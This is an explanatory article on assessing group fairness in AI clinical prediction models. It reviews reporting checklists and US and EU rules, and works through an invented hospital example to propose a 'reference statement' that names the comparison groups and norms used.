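*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) found 63 fairness metrics in 42 publications. Only 19 were designed for healthcare, and only one, the net benefit in each group, measures clinical usefulness. Researchers rarely gave confidence intervals, although many groups were small. The review does not count how often papers on medical models report each metric.

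Studies also differ in which groups they compare and how they define them. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 healthcare studies that assessed fairness between groups. Of these, 67% compared the sexes, 64% racial or ethnic groups and 36% age groups, but only 7% compared people with different incomes. The paper also cites an analysis of 60 papers from a leading fairness conference, which found 14 different sets of racial categories, none of which matched the American census. Other work it cites suggests that small changes in the definitions can double a measured disparity.

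### What the checklists cover

Several documents set out what developers should report. A *datasheet*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, describes a dataset, including who is in it and how its creators identified any subgroups. A *model card*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, briefly describes a trained model, including its intended uses and results for different groups.

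Medicine has its own versions. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for people writing up prediction studies. People judging such studies can use *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), which has 34 questions about how researchers developed and tested the model.

| | People in the data | Target population | Results by group | Comparison group | Reason for choosing it |
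|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Yes | Suitable uses only | No | No | No |
| Model cards | Yes | Intended uses and users | Yes | No | No |
| TRIPOD+AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, with confidence intervals | No | Only a reason for any approach to fairness |
| PROBAST+AI | Yes | Yes, as a check against the intended use | No | No | No |

The table covers the main items and questions. PROBAST+AI's explanatory guidance gives more attention to fairness, but an assessor who relied on the questions alone could approve a study that reported only overall results.

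TRIPOD+AI is the most thorough of the four. Authors should describe known health inequalities, explain how representative their data are, and say whether they assessed the outcome in the same way in every group. They should also report how performance varies between hospitals, if they examined this. But an author could follow every item and still choose whichever comparison made the model look best, because the checklist sets out what to report and does not prescribe how to evaluate a model.

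A fifth set of recommendations, STANDING Together, covers the data behind medical AI, with 18 recommendations for people who create datasets and 11 for people who use them. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to it (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*). Its most useful idea here is the "contextualised group of interest", a group whose members have known or suspected differences in health outcomes related to the model's intended use. For a model that detects skin cancer, this might mean comparing people by skin tone instead of by official racial category.

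Alderman and colleagues also warn that datasets can hide people by grouping them as "other" or by removing those who do not fit the available categories. They do not expect every developer to meet every recommendation, but they say developers should document and explain any they do not meet.

*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) provides a scoring system for checking whether papers follow TRIPOD+AI. This should make it easier to tell whether reporting has improved since 2024, but high scores would not show that authors had justified their comparisons.

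### What the law requires

American rules require more information about the people in a model's data than about the comparison used to judge the model. Since January 2025, a 2024 federal rule known as HTI-1 has required developers of certified health record software to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive model they supply, including the intended patients, the demographic mix of the training data, and measures of the model's validity and fairness. Developers choose the measures, and the rule sets no minimum result. In December 2025 the office responsible for the rule proposed removing these requirements, so hospitals cannot count on continuing to receive the information.

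The federal anti-discrimination rule 45 CFR 92.210, which may affect race-based lung equations, requires hospitals and doctors to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The duty to identify tools does not cover a model with none of these inputs, but the general ban on discrimination still applies to its use. The rule does not define a statistical test or a comparison group.

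In draft guidance issued in January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration recommended that manufacturers of AI medical devices show how well their data represent the intended patients and report performance in subgroups. Such guidance is not binding.

In the European Union, Article 10 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and that suit the people and places the system is for. Many AI medical devices count as high-risk. The rules were originally due to apply to them in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest. Under either date, Article 10 does not yet bind these devices in December 2026. It covers the choice of data and does not specify which groups' results an auditor should compare.

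### A reference statement

Developers could fill this gap with a short *reference statement* for each model, listing the populations behind its results. The table below combines fields from the checklists with others that the earlier examples show are needed. It uses the invented model with a sensitivity of 90% in group A, 80% in B and 95% in C, and adds some invented details about the hospital. The last column shows whether TRIPOD+AI's main checklist covers the field.

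| Field | Entry | In TRIPOD+AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether to use the model to choose patients for a diagnostic scan | Yes |
| Target population | Adults referred to the hospital with symptoms of the disease | Yes |
| People evaluated | Everyone referred in one year, of whom 400 had the disease; all had the scan, whatever the model predicted | Yes |
| Groups and how the hospital recorded identity | A, B and C, as patients described themselves at registration | Groups only, unless identity is an input to the model |
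| Comparison group and reason | A minimum of 85%, because doctors without the model detect 85% of cases; chosen before the evaluation | **No** |
| Adjustments and reason | None, because the hospital wants to know how many of its actual patients the model will miss | **No** |
| Norm population | None, because the model does not score patients against a norm | **No** |
| Sample sizes and results | A: 288 of 320 cases detected (95% confidence interval 86–93%); B: 48 of 60 (68–88%); C: 19 of 20 (76–99%) | Yes |
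| Results under alternatives | B is behind by 5 points (the minimum), 8.3 (average of the groups), 8.75 (whole population), 10 (A), 10.3 (everyone else) or 15 (C) | **No** |

The four fields marked "No" are also missing from PROBAST+AI's questions and from the standard headings of datasheets and model cards. An author could include most of this information under TRIPOD+AI's broader items on fairness and on the choice of performance measures, but nothing prompts them to.

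The statement shows that B is the group to worry about, but also that the evidence is limited. The confidence interval for B includes 85%, so the model may meet the minimum there. If the true sensitivity in B is 80%, estimating it with a margin of error of 5 percentage points would require about 246 patients from B with the disease, four times as many as the hospital has.

The norm population doesn't matter for this model, but it is essential for many others. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes Danish charts that doctors use to judge whether a fetus is growing normally. The norm comes from Scandinavian data, and doctors apply it to every mother in Denmark. Healthy babies in families of Southeast Asian descent may be smaller, so the charts can lead to unnecessary tests and worry. A reference statement for the charts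 would name the Scandinavian population and give the share of healthy babies in each group who fall below the cut-off.

### Trying other references

The last row of the statement is a *sensitivity analysis*, which repeats a calculation under different reasonable assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes. (This is unrelated to a model's sensitivity.) B is behind in all six comparisons, but whether A does well depends on the comparison.

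A hospital also has to decide how large a gap it will tolerate. If it will accept a shortfall of up to 8 points, B fails whenever the comparison figure is above a certain value:

switching value = B's sensitivity + tolerated gap = 80% + 8 = 88%

B passes against the minimum of 85% and fails against the other five. Reporting the switching value lets readers apply a comparison the auditor did not consider. For example, if another hospital's doctors detect 91% of cases, B fails against them.

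The six alternatives don't compare the model with the care B's patients receive now, a comparison that may matter more to them. The hospital's doctors detect 85% of cases overall, but they might detect only 75% in B. If so, the model would find five more of every 100 cases in B, even though it falls short of the minimum, and rejecting it for that shortfall would harm the group the minimum was meant to protect. If the doctors detect 88% in B, the model would find fewer cases than they do. The auditor should therefore report the doctors' results for each group as well as the model's, where the data exist.

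The same approach works for norms. A laboratory could print a patient's lung function score under both the race-specific and the race-neutral equation when the two equations lead to different diagnoses. The woman whose scores were −1.46 and −2.43 under two racial norms would then know that her diagnosis depended on the norm. Her doctor would have a reason to look at her symptoms and earlier results before deciding.

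Even with a sensitivity analysis, the statement should name a main comparison and give the reason for it, with the alternatives reported as a check. The comparisons are not all equally relevant, and an auditor who lists six results without recommending one leaves the reader to pick the most convenient.

### Choosing before seeing the results

A developer who knows the results can nearly always find a comparison that suits them. In the example, the developer could say that sensitivity in B is 94% of the minimum, while a critic could say that the model is four times as likely to miss a patient in B as one in C, and both would be correct. The developer could also set the minimum at 80% after seeing B's result, so that every group would pass.

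The simplest safeguard is to write down the comparison group, the tolerated gap and any adjustments before the evaluation. TRIPOD+AI already includes items on study registration and where to find the protocol, so researchers can record these choices in either place. A hospital buying a model could go further and choose the comparison, since it has less interest than the seller in a flattering result.

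Fixing the comparison in advance also avoids the exaggeration that comes from choosing the best-off group after seeing the results. Auditors should still report unexpected problems, such as a model missing most cases in people over 85, but they should add that the comparison was unplanned and needs checking with new data. An early choice can still be a poor one. A developer could set a minimum of 60% in advance, and readers could tell how undemanding it was only from the stated reason.

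### Checking at each hospital

Results from one hospital may not hold at another. Wang and colleagues cite a model for acute kidney injury that performed excellently at the hospital where it was developed but worse at five others, because patients' risk factors differed. In their checklist, they therefore ask whether the training data represent the patients where the model will be used. Chakradeo and colleagues give the example of SCORE2, which estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease and adjusts its predictions to four broad regions of Europe. Dutch studies found that it still worked less well for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin.

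A hospital can run a new model for a time without showing the predictions to doctors, then compare them with what happened. The main difficulty is getting enough patients. If B has 15% of the cases and a hospital sees 100 cases a year, it will take more than 16 years to collect the 246 patients from B in the earlier calculation. Seventeen such hospitals could collect that many in a year, but their combined figure might hide a sensitivity of 90% in some hospitals and 70% in others. It would make sense to publish the pooled result for each group along with the variation between hospitals, even though the figures for individual hospitals will be imprecise.

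Norms are easier to check locally, because every healthy volunteer provides information. Suppose a hospital measures 40 healthy people from one group whose true average is half a standard deviation below the norm. If the norm fitted well, about two of them would fall below the lower limit of normal, so the hospital could investigate if it found six or more. This check would detect the problem only about 39% of the time. Testing the group's average z-score, which has a standard error of about 0.16 with 40 people, would detect it about 88% of the time at the usual level of significance. The volunteers still have to be healthy, and, as with lung function, the hospital could not tell from a low average alone what caused it.

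Hospitals also need to repeat these checks. Matos and colleagues describe a study in which researchers used data from 2013 to build models that predicted complications after surgery in American veterans, then followed the models' performance for ten years. The pneumonia model lost accuracy over time, and lost more for Black patients than for white patients. A statement based only on the original evaluation would have become misleading.

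### Asking patients

Patients can point out comparisons that developers overlook. Mahamadou and colleagues interviewed 28 people at Stanford Health Care, including patients, clinicians and developers, about three predictive tools meant to reduce unnecessary laboratory tests, detect a rare heart condition, and identify patients likely to return to hospital. The interviewers asked whether any patients or clinicians might be more likely to be harmed than others. The answers pointed to 11 groups at risk, six of them for the laboratory tool. Most of the groups shared a social or clinical circumstance rather than a race or sex. By contrast, 90% of the published studies in the same team's review used demographic groups.

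The interviews are evidence of what people worry about, but the team did not report that the tools worked less well for these 11 groups. The patients came from one medical centre's existing programme for patient partners and may not resemble patients with less time or less trust in the hospital. An auditor could use interviews like these to decide which groups to examine, then measure the model's performance in each.

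Patients can also help choose the comparison, because the choice depends partly on what they are owed. Some might accept a model that is no worse for them than their present care, while others might object to any model that works better for another group. Developers rarely ask patients about this, and eight of the nine studies in the review of pathology models did not mention involving them. The item on patient involvement was almost left out of TRIPOD+AI because only 69% of the experts surveyed supported it, just below the 70% threshold. It was included after discussion at a final meeting.

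### Missing identities and small numbers

A statement of the reference population cannot describe groups that the hospital never recorded, as with the brain scans whose donors' race was unknown. Even a few missing records can make a disparity impossible to measure. Suppose that, besides the 400 patients in the example, another 40 had the disease, and the model detected it in 24 of them. Each of the 40 belongs to either A or B, but their records don't show which.

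| Where the 40 patients belong | Sensitivity in A | Sensitivity in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 16 missed cases in A, the 24 detected cases in B | 288 / 336 = 85.7% | 72 / 84 = 85.7% | 0 points |
| All in A | 312 / 360 = 86.7% | 48 / 60 = 80% | 6.7 points |
| All in B | 288 / 320 = 90% | 72 / 100 = 72% | 18 points |
| The 24 detected cases in A, the 16 missed cases in B | 312 / 344 = 90.7% | 48 / 76 = 63.2% | 27.5 points |

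Only 9% of the patients have no recorded identity, but the gap could be anything from zero to 27.5 points. The extremes are unlikely, and an auditor who knew something about the patients whose identity goes unrecorded could narrow the range. Leaving these patients out would give a gap of 10 points and conceal the uncertainty. It would also hide that the model detects only 60% of their cases.

People with missing records sometimes fare worse. Matos and colleagues report a test of a commercial model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate, in which researchers divided each group's area under the curve by that of a reference group. The ratio was above 1 for most groups, but 0.93 for patients of unknown ethnicity. Gao and colleagues note that recorded identities can also be wrong, for example when staff without adequate training enter a patient's gender identity. A reference statement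 should therefore report results for people with no recorded identity as a separate group, and say who recorded everyone else's identity.

Collecting more data on identity carries its own risks, because patients may fear that someone will use the information against them. The EU's AI Act makes an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only if other data would not be enough. Developers must protect the data and delete them afterwards.

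Privacy rules can also limit what an auditor publishes about small groups. Researchers using American Medicare data, for example, must withhold counts from 1 to 10 because readers might be able to identify people in the group. If these rules applied to the example, the hospital could not publish the number of missed cases in C, which is one. It would also have to withhold the number detected, because readers could use it to work out the number missed. The hospital would then have to drop C as a comparison group or combine several years of data. Combining C with B would satisfy the rule but make B's results look better.

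### When would a statement change a decision?

People who buy, approve or monitor models are the most likely to use a table of reference populations, and it will help them only if they have decided what they would do about a bad result. A doctor with one available model and ten minutes for each patient will probably not read it. Like the critics of levelling down, Matos and colleagues prefer a minimum performance for every group to equal results regardless of the consequences. A minimum leads to a decision more directly than a list of gaps does, provided that the hospital has also decided how to respond when a model falls below it.

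In the example, the hospital could refuse the model, use it only for A and C, flag more patients in B, or ask doctors to recheck patients in B whom the model did not flag. Each option has drawbacks. To see how much work rechecking could involve, suppose 1,200 patients from B are referred and 60 have the disease. If the model misses 12 of those 60 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 1,140, doctors would have to recheck 1,038 patients to find at most 12 cases. The hospital might do this if rechecking means reading a scan for a minute. If it means an invasive test, the hospital would probably do better to ask the developer for a more accurate model.
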